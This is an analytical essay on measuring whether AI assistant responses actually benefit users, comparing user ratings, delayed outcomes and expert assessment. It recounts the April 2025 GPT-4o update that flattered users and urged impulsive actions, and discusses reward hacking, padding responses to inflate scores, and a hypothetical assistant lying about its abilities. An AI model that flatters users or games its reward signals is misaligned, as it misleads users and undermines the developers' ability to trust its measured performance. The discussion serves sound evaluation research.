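Experts are often skilled at some parts of their job and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. For example, auditors may be good with hard data, such as money owed by customers, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein list accountants among the professions in which researchers have found real expertise, and clinical psychologists and personnel selectors among those who performed poorly.

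The accountant's judgement of the double count therefore deserves a good deal of trust. Bookkeeping has firm rules, mistakes show up when the accounts don't match the bank statement, and anyone can check the entries without relying on intuition. The same accountant may have little idea how an investor will react to a business that loses $10,000 a month, unless they have sat through many investor meetings.

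A career adviser who has seen many angry clients calm down overnight has had quick feedback about that, so their support for the employee waiting until morning deserves some weight. The adviser has weaker evidence on whether the employee should leave the firm, because some clients never report back, those who do may report years later, and none can say how the other choice would have gone.

Of the three, a couples therapist is in the worst position to assess the refusal. Therapists mostly see couples in trouble, and their advice can affect what they later observe. If a therapist predicts that a relationship is finished and encourages the man to leave, he may do so, and the therapist will seem to have been right, like the physician on the typhoid ward. Even an experienced therapist would be guessing about what the messages contain.

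When cues are weak, a simple formula often predicts better than a professional, mainly because it applies the same weights every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between the two, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, professionals did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Formulas had a large advantage in predicting job turnover and occupational choice, among other subjects. A formula based on savings, dependants and demand for the employee's skills might therefore be better than a career adviser at judging the advice to wait. But someone would have to build it from the later outcomes of many similar employees, which are difficult to collect.

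### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to choose between user ratings and expert impressions when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI later said its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

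The test results before release were mostly favorable. The model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test conversations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced model designers spend time with each new model, which staff informally call "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in its release process measured it.

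OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed the testers' doubts. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

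In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would mean relying more on users' later judgement, which can miss harm they never discover. In a fuller account published on May 2, OpenAI gave more weight to testers. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if an A/B test looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early.

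The episode shows that ratings from an A/B test can favor a version that its developer withdraws within days. It is weaker evidence that experts can identify the better version. "Slightly off" is vague, and a tester could dislike a model's tone without noticing that it gives bad advice. OpenAI also wrote its account after the update had failed, when it is easy to see a vague doubt as a warning. Baron and Hershey's experiments on outcome bias give some reason to be wary of such judgments in hindsight.

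OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose a company makes 20 updates, 2 of them harmful, and testers say that both harmful ones feel off but say the same about 6 of the 18 good ones. Only 2 of the 8 warnings would be correct, and a company that acted on every warning would hold back three good updates for each harmful one. That might be a reasonable trade-off, but the GPT-4o episode alone isn't enough to establish the real ratio.

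The testers judged whether the model felt helpful and respectful and followed OpenAI's written principles, which is closer to judging professional standards than to judging benefit directly. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend before it changed course, so this was not simply a case of experts being right and users wrong.

Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a more formal approach, in which OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they could elicit bad responses, the score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These tests improved on the one in April because they measured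 how often the model was sycophantic as well as whether people liked it.

A low sycophancy score still doesn't establish benefit, because an assistant that wrongly corrected the second founder could get one too.

An improvement may also leave ratings unchanged. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", part of an effort to help ChatGPT recognize risks that only become clear over time. It found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without them. This suggests that the summaries don't annoy users, but it doesn't show whether they protect the few users who need them.

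### How often experts agree

If two experts often disagree about the same responses, they can't both be measuring benefit accurately. Medicine has some of the best data on such disagreement. In HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, physicians judge whether an AI response meets a written criterion, such as seeking enough context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. In most cases, two physicians had judged the same response by the same criterion.

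The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases and agreed in the other 77.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they judged that responses met the criterion 77% of the time. Two physicians who answered at random, but with that same tendency, would agree in

0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65%

of cases. The real physicians were therefore only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. HealthBench's creators put agreement between physicians lower still, at 55% to 75%.

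Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of disagreement. In a separate group decision, physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement among physicians, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Perhaps physicians can agree that a good response should admit when medicine has no settled answer, but have to guess when they don't know the patient's circumstances. Career advisers would probably also disagree about the employee if they didn't know about his savings.

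Giving experts more facts may help less than this suggests, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Replacing unusually harsh or lenient physicians wouldn't help much either, because differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgements. Most of the rest was specific to particular cases. Some of that remainder may be inconsistency, but no physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much.

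OpenAI found similar levels of agreement in more sensitive conversations. For *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 responses in conversations involving severe mental illness, suicide or emotional reliance on AI. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from an updated GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic.

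The comparison between the two models is more trustworthy than any one clinician's opinion of a single response, because random differences partly cancel out over hundreds of responses. Errors that the experts share do not cancel out, so experts can agree closely and still be wrong. For example, a hundred accountants who saw only a conversation might all wrongly conclude that the second founder had counted revenue twice, because none of them knew about the renewals.

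### Patients and their medical records

Experts can also disagree with the people who received the help. Chang and colleagues (2006), in *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, studied 236 vulnerable patients aged 65 or over in two American managed care organizations. The patients rated their health care overall and answered questions about how well their doctors communicated. The researchers assessed technical quality, mostly from medical records and interviews, using indicators of good care for 22 conditions.

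Patients whose doctors communicated better gave higher overall ratings, but the technical quality of their care had no significant association with the ratings. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The patient satisfaction trap*, the average rating was 8 out of 10, although patients had received the recommended care only 55% of the time.

These patients were in much the same position as the founder. A patient can tell whether a doctor listens and explains things clearly, but may not know that the doctor should have ordered a test. Chang told RAND (2006), the research organization that helped lead the study, that understanding technical quality requires looking at medical records.

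But the indicators measured whether doctors followed professional standards, and the study didn't compare patients' later health or happiness. Two patients could receive the same recommended care and benefit very differently from it. Good communication may also have benefits that the technical score misses, for instance by helping a patient take the right pills. The study covered a fairly small group of older people and could have missed a weak association. Chang and colleagues recommend using both patients' evaluations and independent assessments of technical quality, which makes sense if each captures part of good care.

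### Authors, reviewers and padded reviews

Scientific peer review is a closer parallel to frustrating help. Before a conference accepts a paper, other researchers criticize it in written reviews and recommend whether to accept it. A harsh review can save an author from publishing a mistake, but few authors enjoy reading one. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked participants in NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, to rate the quality of reviews from 1 to 7. The raters included the papers' authors, other reviewers of the same papers, the senior reviewers who oversaw them, and outside researchers with relevant expertise.

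Authors strongly preferred reviews that recommended acceptance. To check whether this was because those reviews were better, Goldberg and colleagues found 418 pairs in which the same author had rated one favorable and one unfavorable review of the same paper. The two reviews in each pair were similar in length, and people other than the authors had given them average quality ratings within a point of each other. Authors still rated the favorable review about 1.4 points higher. They also thought it was better supported, was more constructive, and showed a better understanding of the paper.

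Some of the authors may have been right. An author knows the paper better than almost anyone and may see that a critical reviewer has misread an equation, as the second founder sees that the assistant has misread her columns. But this probably doesn't explain such a large gap between the authors' ratings of favorable and critical reviews, since the other groups' ratings showed no strong relationship with how favorable a review was.

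Those other raters instead favored longer reviews, even when the extra text was useless. In a randomized experiment, 458 outside researchers each rated one of ten reviews, either in its original form or in a longer version. Goldberg and colleagues had written the longer versions by repeating summaries, copying in the paper's abstract and adding other filler, which raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Raters were especially likely to think that the padded versions covered everything they should.

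Using experts therefore removed most of the bias toward welcome news but left a bias toward length, which Chen and colleagues also found among ordinary users of AI. When two raters scored the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for random scores.

All the raters were volunteers whose answers had no consequences for the reviewers or the papers, so they may have been less careful than someone making a real decision. For example, an accountant whose client will act on the assessment might be less impressed by filler.

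### The objection that expert assessment is paternalistic

Suppose the founder gives the correction a thumbs-down, an accountant concludes that it helped her, and the developer believes the accountant. Some people would say that the developer has treated her paternalistically. The objection can be set out in four premises:

1. Adults have the authority to decide what is good for their own lives.
2. A user exercises this authority by rating a response.
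3. A developer who accepts an expert's opinion over the user's rating sets that exercise of authority aside.
4. Setting it aside for the user's own good is paternalistic, and wrong without a special justification.

The first premise is plausible for the founder and the employee, but less so for someone having a psychotic episode. The suspicious man's authority over his own life doesn't extend to his partner's phone.

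The second premise is more doubtful. The founder exercises authority over her business when she decides which figure to show the investor. When she presses thumbs-down, she expresses a reaction or an opinion, and people can be wrong about what helped them. The earlier argument that users are usually the best judges of their own affairs is a reason to take her rating seriously as evidence, but it doesn't make the rating a decision about her business.

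If the second premise fails, so does the third. The accountant has disagreed with the founder's opinion but hasn't overridden any of her choices.

Even if a rating counts as a choice, the fourth premise confuses judging what would benefit someone with overriding them. A doctor can believe that a patient would live longer with an operation and still accept the patient's refusal. Carter defines paternalism as involving coercive interference, and an accountant who scores an old conversation doesn't interfere with anyone. The founder can still present $60,000 as her revenue. An assistant that falsely told the employee it couldn't write letters after ten at night would be overriding him, even if an expert had approved the lie.

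Anyone who opposes paternalism because it makes people worse off is already judging what benefits other people, so they can't object to such judgements in general.

An expert can still judge badly by assuming that the user shares their values. A career adviser who prizes security may conclude that resigning was bad for an employee who would gladly give up half his salary for creative work. The adviser would be wrong about what benefits him, but could often correct the mistake by asking what he wants. Expert assessment can therefore draw on the user's own views rather than compete with them.

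### When expert scores train the assistant

The distinction between judging and overriding is harder to maintain if the developer trains the assistant on the expert's scores, because the scores then affect which responses users receive. If career advisers consistently score advice to wait higher, an assistant may learn to give that advice instead of writing the letter. The employee never sees the response he asked for and may not know that training made it less likely, so he cannot refuse the advisers' judgment the way a patient can turn down an operation.

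Clinicians working with OpenAI rated responses. Some also wrote ideal responses, and others gave guidance on OpenAI's approach. OpenAI also reviewed its definitions and policies with outside mental health experts. From this work, it builds detailed guides to desirable and undesirable behavior, which it uses to train the model and measure its progress.

Expert assessment is easy to defend when a user believes that aircraft are inserting thoughts into his head, because the belief itself may prevent him from judging what would help. It is harder to defend for emotional reliance, because a contented adult who prefers a chatbot's company could fairly object that they never asked for the clinicians' opinion. One of the guides distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. In OpenAI's example, a user says they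 like talking to AI more than to real people, and the assistant gently encourages them to connect with others too.

That complaint is more serious when the response leaves the user less free to act. The person who prefers chatbots can ignore the encouragement and keep talking. Correcting the founder gives her more information and leaves the decision to her. If the assistant writes the employee's letter and advises him to wait before sending it, he can still resign before bed. Refusing to write the letter limits him more, although he could write it himself or use another assistant. Experts could therefore give separate scores for whether a response benefits the user and whether it leaves the decision with the user, and a developer could train on both.

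Training on user ratings has this problem too, because it lets some people's preferences determine what others receive. The employee has no more say over strangers who enjoy flattery than over a panel of career advisers. Letting users choose how the assistant behaves would give him some say, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI said it was working on a choice of default personalities. If he chooses while calm, his choice might even protect him from what he asks for at night.

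Training an assistant on expert scores also makes those scores less trustworthy as a measure. An assistant rewarded by experts like the ones at NeurIPS could raise its scores by writing longer responses that help nobody. A developer who tests the assistant with the same kind of score might then mistake the extra length for progress.

A similar caution applies to OpenAI's automated tests. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, the share of responses that complied with its guides rose from 27% for an earlier version of GPT-5 to 92% for the updated one. Because the same guides had shaped the training, the increase shows that the model learned to follow them but not how much better off users were. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card reports further safety tests graded by language models. The clinicians' review is a more independent check because people judged the responses, but they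 too judged from the conversations, without knowing what happened to the users afterwards.

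## What agreement and disagreement between the measures show

None of the four measures is a good proxy for benefit in every situation, but they tend to fail for different reasons. A developer who knows what each one can detect can use a conflict between two of them to help identify which fact is in dispute.

| Case | Immediate rating | Later judgement | Delayed outcome | Expert assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
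| Correction (the founder) | Detects an irritating tone and some false corrections. Likeliest error: a low score for a true correction. | Detects corrections that events proved right or wrong. Likeliest error: no credit for a mistake fixed in time. | Detects whether the final page was right. Likeliest error: taking the investor's mood for an effect of the correction. | Detects errors in the figures. Likeliest error: misreading an entry that only the user can explain. |
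| Refusal (the suspicious man) | Detects that the user left without help. Likeliest error: the same low score for needed and needless refusals. | Detects needless refusals that cost the user something. Likeliest error: no credit for harm that never happened. | Detects differences in harm between large groups. Likeliest error: leaving out harm to other people. | Detects how dangerous the request is. Likeliest error: a wrong guess about something nobody can check, such as consent. |
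| Unwelcome advice (the employee) | Detects advice that ignored what the user said. Likeliest error: taking tonight's wish for a lasting aim. | Detects whether the user is glad of the result, by their own values. Likeliest error: approval of whatever happened. | Detects average effects on money and well-being. Likeliest error: the wrong date or the wrong outcome. | Detects advice that is rash on the facts given. Likeliest error: the expert's values in place of the user's. |

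No measure is best in every case, because the deciding fact is in a different place each time. For the founder, it is in her books, so an accountant who can see them will usually judge the correction better than she can. For the employee, his own view at breakfast and how similar employees fared on average are better evidence than a career adviser's reading of the conversation. For the man who suspects his partner, part of the answer is in her messages, which nobody should read to score a response.

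Immediate ratings are weakest as a measure of benefit when the assistant refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. The participants' opinions depended largely on how the assistant responded and hardly at all on why they had asked. A jealous man and a man helping his partner in hospital might therefore rate the same refusal similarly. The ratings could still help a developer choose how to refuse, since giving general information without actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

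But only the immediate rating comes from someone who knows the user's situation and still remembers the exchange clearly. A developer who stopped collecting ratings would lose the quickest sign of mistakes like those in the three twin cases.

### Separating the founder from her twin

Both founders would give the blunt correction the same low score. Four checks can help show which founder received good help. The scores below are invented and out of 5. The scores for the gentle wording are averages from other founders in the same position, because a founder who has already seen one version can't react to the other as if it were new.

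| Check | Founder who counted revenue twice | Twin whose figures were sound |
|---|---|---|
| Her scores for accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction, blunt wording | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| The same three scores, gentle wording | 2, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Uninvolved raters' score for accuracy, from the conversation alone | 4 | 4 |
| Uninvolved raters' score for accuracy, with the entries explained | 5 | 1 |
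| Follow-up a month later | Her accountant removed $25,000 | Her accountant changed nothing |

Asking users to rate accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction separately shows what they are complaining about. The employee might give 4 for accuracy, 2 for usefulness and 1 for satisfaction, and the developer would see from this that he doesn't dispute any facts. Both founders dispute the accuracy of the correction, so someone needs to check the figures.

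Ratings of separate qualities aren't always independent. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had 117 crowd workers read conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and score them on 18 qualities. Most of the scores, including those for accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction, followed a single general impression. Individual raters were also unreliable. Only 30% of the variation in a single rater's accuracy scores reflected differences between the conversations, compared with 69% when the researchers averaged the scores of about five raters. Users who rate their own conversations may do better, but a question with a checkable answer is safer. For example, if the developer asks which figure is wrong and why, the twin can reply that one column records renewals.

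The next check varies the tone while keeping the content fixed. In the invented scores, gentler wording raises both founders' satisfaction by two points and leaves accuracy unchanged. The tone therefore explains some of their displeasure, but neither founder has changed her mind about the figure.

A developer has to make sure that the gentler version still makes the same claim. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 504 research papers to sound either more confident or more cautious, with instructions to leave the scientific content alone. When they compared each version with the original on an automated test of factual consistency, the cautious versions scored lowest, at 0.895. This rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed words that express doubt or certainty, so the low score partly reflected a change of tone rather than content.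 For a single correction, a person can check that both versions name the same entries and the same $25,000.

Uninvolved raters don't resent the correction, but if they see only the conversation, they may find the correction equally plausible in both cases. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, two people and an automated judge rated 990 results from outside the conversation. A language model that played the user and knew the user's full need separated successes from failures better than they did. The raters in the founder's case likewise need the spreadsheet entries and her explanation of the columns.

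Finally, the developer can follow up a random sample of corrections, whatever their ratings. Suppose accountants check the books behind 100 corrections and find that 80 were right and 20 wrong. The true share of right corrections then probably lies between about 72% and 88%. This is above the roughly 66% at which, on the earlier figures, blunt corrections start to do more good than silence. The developer can also use the sample to estimate how often a disliked correction is right, which ratings alone can't show. If 40 of the right corrections and 18 of the wrong ones got a thumbs-down, as in the earlier example, about 69% of the disliked corrections were right.

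The sample has to be random because the cases that are easiest to follow up are rarely typical. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities who met to discuss this kind of problem. Companies tend to stop ordinary experiments early if the effects are very large, so the ones that run for months are unrepresentative of the rest. A developer who followed up only the founders who complained would also have an unrepresentative sample.

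These checks work less well for the other two cases. Uninvolved readers can see that the employee's twin had already signed a contract, because he said so. For the first employee, a follow-up has to cover many people and ask what they did with the advice. Most will probably have followed it, since Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that 60% of participants in the British trial of personal advice followed the advice they got, even on severe, high-stakes problems. For the suspicious man, none of the four checks can establish whether his partner consented.

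### Predicting a later outcome from several early measures

A developer who has to choose between two assistants this month can't wait a year for outcomes. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) propose combining several early measures into one prediction of the later outcome, with weights based on past data instead of opinions about which measure matters most.

The method uses two sets of data. In an experiment, the researcher knows which assistant each user had and has the early measures, but not the later outcome. In a set of older records, the researcher has the early measures and the later outcome, but doesn't need to know which assistant each person used. Let S be the early measures, X what the researcher knew about the person beforehand, and Y the later outcome. The surrogate index is the average outcome in the older records among people with the same S and X:

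index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].

If the experiment assigned users to assistants A and B at random, the estimated effect of A over B is

average index among A's users − average index among B's users.

In the simplest version of the index, each early measure has a fixed weight. Suppose that in older records of founders, an extra point on the immediate rating predicts 1 more point of well-being after a year, and an extra point on an accountant's accuracy rating predicts 4 more. If a candid assistant lowers immediate ratings by 1.5 points and raises accuracy by 1, its estimated effect on well-being is 1 × (−1.5) + 4 × 1 = 2.5 points. The candid assistant scores higher on the index, even though users prefer the other one.

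The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: among users with the same X, which assistant they got is unrelated to how they would have fared with either. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: S and X together meet Prentice's condition, so also knowing which assistant someone used doesn't help to predict Y.
- Comparability: people with the same S and X have the same distribution of outcomes in the older records as in the experiment.

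These two datasets can't show whether the assumptions are true, because neither contains both the assistant and the later outcome. But using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of predicting purchases from clicks on an advertisement. Clicks are a reasonable guide if the advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error, because people who arrive by clickbait tend to leave quickly.

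Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job training program for welfare recipients whose long-term result they already knew. In Riverside, the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. An index built from records in three other places, using only the first six quarters, predicted 6.1 points. Averaging the effect over those six quarters would have given an overestimate of 11.7 points, because the early gains faded.

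*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found similar success with revenue. After the first month, estimates from an index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

Revenue and employment are easier to define than benefit. A developer who trains an index to predict whether users renew their subscriptions still needs a reason to think that renewal means the assistant helped the user.

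An index can also give too much weight to an early measure that accompanies good outcomes without causing them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with users made them feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment than one that avoided it. This boost faded over repeated conversations and brought no lasting improvement in well-being. Yet in older records, good moods would probably predict later well-being, because cheerful people tend to report both. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for such cases, where an unmeasured factor affects both the early measures and the outcome.

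### Why training on the index can break it

Even an index that predicts the outcome well may stop doing so once a developer trains an assistant to raise it. The older records reflect past responses, but training rewards any response that improves the early measures, including responses that were rare in those records and do not improve the outcome.

Suppose the assistant learns to pad its corrections, and accountants give padded corrections an extra point for accuracy. The index then predicts 4 more points of well-being, but the founder gains nothing. Comparability fails because a high accuracy score no longer predicts the same outcomes as it did in the records. Surrogacy also fails because, among founders whose corrections got the same score, those with the new assistant do worse on average.

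*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines this problem. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true goal under the base policy, which is how the system behaves before further training. Reward hacking occurs when training to raise the proxy leaves the system doing worse on the true goal than it did before. In one simulation, a designer wants shorter commutes and rewards higher average speed, because the two go together when people drive normally. A system trained to raise average speed made commutes longer. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in training on human ratings.

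A version of this problem, which Sigerson and colleagues call "metric gaming", has also occurred outside simulations, on online platforms. A company might find that people who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60, and start sending everyone a notification every seventh day. More people are then active on day 7, but because the notification prompted them, their activity is weak evidence that they will be active on day 60.

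The experts at the workshop thought that early effects rarely reverse in the long term. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of experiments. But the experts considered reversals more common for changes to the quality of content. Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. That group was more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. Making an assistant more candid is also a change in quality, so reversals may be more likely there than they are in general. Activity on a platform is also not the same as benefit to the user.

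One remedy is to penalize the assistant for moving too far from its base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the stronger the correlation between proxy and goal, the smaller this penalty can be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a system against a set of plausible proxies, so that it gains less by exploiting the faults of any one. Neither remedy removes the need to check outcomes again after training. The penalty also makes the base policy's faults harder to train away, including any tendency to flatter users.

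### Rules for when the measures conflict

When the founder's rating and the accountant's assessment disagree, the developer has to decide which to act on. One rule is to defer to the user unless there is specific evidence of error, such as two entries for the same invoice. An accountant's general suspicion would not be enough. The rule protects the twin from experts who misread her columns, and the employee from advisers who value security more than he does.

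The rule's weakness is that many errors leave no evidence, and finding the rest costs money. A developer who can check the books in only 1 conversation out of 100 will defer to the founder in the other 99, so an assistant trained on the results will mostly learn not to challenge inflated revenue figures. The rule also defers most to users whose mistakes are hardest to prove, such as those who still believe a conspiracy theory that an assistant encouraged.

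A different rule lets experts' concerns block a change but never lets experts promote one. This makes sense if experts are better at recognizing danger than at knowing what a particular adult should want. OpenAI made a promise similar to the blocking part of this rule after the GPT-4o episode, when it said testers' doubts could stop a release.

If experts can only block releases, user ratings still determine which of the remaining versions is chosen. Suppose experts block any release that scores more than 5 points worse than the previous one on a 100-point sycophancy scale. Ten releases that each add 4 points would all pass, leaving the assistant 40 points more sycophantic. Comparing each release with a fixed earlier version would prevent this drift. But a candid version still couldn't replace a pleasing one that users rated higher, even if experts preferred the candid one.

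The developer could also weight each measure by its record on followed-up cases. Suppose accountants who read only the conversation and the spreadsheet are correct 90% of the time, whether the correction is right or wrong. In the invented sample, the odds that a correction with a thumbs-down was wrong are 18 to 40. If an accountant then says it was right, the odds become

18 × 0.1 to 40 × 0.9,

or 1.8 to 36, which is a chance of about 5%. If the accountant says it was wrong, they become 16.2 to 4, or about 80%. The thumbs-down still matters, but the accountant's opinion matters more because it has a better record.

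This rule is only as reliable as the cases that were followed up. A measure's record on corrections is weak evidence of how well it works for refusals, whose successes are hard to observe, and the record goes out of date as training changes the assistant. For career advice, someone must first decide which outcome counts as success, and the rule will give more weight to measures that reflect that person's values. Sigerson and colleagues accept that decision-makers should adjust an estimate when they know how a new case differs from past ones. That is sensible, but it also lets a company explain away any result it dislikes.

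Each rule seems best suited to a different row of the table. Records work well for corrections, many of which accountants can check. Deference is easier to defend for advice about the user's own life. For refusals, expert vetoes can stop a release that helps with dangerous requests, while users' ratings somewhat discourage needless refusals. However, the man's ratings still don't include his partner's view.

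### When every measure makes the same mistake

Combining measures is less useful if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two raters each judge corrections correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree in 68% of cases, with both right in 64% and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree in every case but are right only 80% of the time, so the pair that agrees more is less informative. The calculation with the thumbs-down and the accountant also assumed independent mistakes. It gave an 80% chance that a correction was wrong when both counted against it, which would be too high if the same things tended to mislead the founder and the accountant.

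A shared preference for confident prose could produce this kind of agreement. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that crowdworkers missed some factual errors and judged assertive responses to be more factual. Yet assertive wording can be a poor guide to accuracy. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's answers sounded and how certain the model was internally. Both results concern older models, and newer ones may express doubt more accurately.

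Automated judges show a similar preference. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave their rewritten papers to six language models to review. All six favored the confident version over the cautious one, by ratios from 1.3 to 7. The largest ratio was for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It would have accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of papers and only the cautious version for 2.8%. It showed this bias even though its scores on the original papers agreed with human reviewers' scores better than the reviewers agreed with one another.

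The experiment gives stronger evidence that the models penalize caution than that they reward confidence. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions may have read oddly, since they contained 13.6 expressions of doubt per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals.

Experts may share some of users' tastes. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared advice from language models with popular advice from Reddit. They preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. GPT-4o may have given better advice, but if the experts liked its manner as much as users do, their ratings would not be an independent check on users' ratings.

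In the founder's case, the better response was cautious and asked her to check whether the $25,000 appeared twice. If users, accountants and automated judges all disliked caution, they would all give that response lower scores, and their agreement would seem to confirm that the blunt assertion was better.

A preference for confidence isn't always a mistake, because confident wording can change what people do. On the earlier figures, a correction that is 80% likely to be right has an average benefit of 5 points over silence if the founder has a 70% chance of believing it. If confident wording raised that chance to 90%, the benefit would rise to 0.9 × (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30) − 2 = 7. But if the correction were only 50% likely to be right, the same wording would lower the benefit from −5.5 to −6.5. Confident wording helps her when the assistant is usually right, but raters can't tell from the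 prose whether it is.

Adding more judges of the same kind won't solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research that found language models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, though panels of smaller models from different companies can reduce bias. Comparing automated judges with people also misses preferences that both share. *Judging the Judges* (2026) defines a judge's bias as a systematic preference that human readers don't share, so a shared preference doesn't count as bias.

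A developer can test for a shared error by preparing true and false corrections, each in a confident and a cautious version. If users, accountants and automated judges all give higher scores to the confident versions of false corrections, their agreement on other confident corrections deserves less trust. This test only finds errors caused by features the developer already suspects. To catch other shared errors, the developer should include at least one measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the response. For example, an accountant who sees only the page that reached the investor can count the remaining errors without knowing how the assistant phrased its warning.
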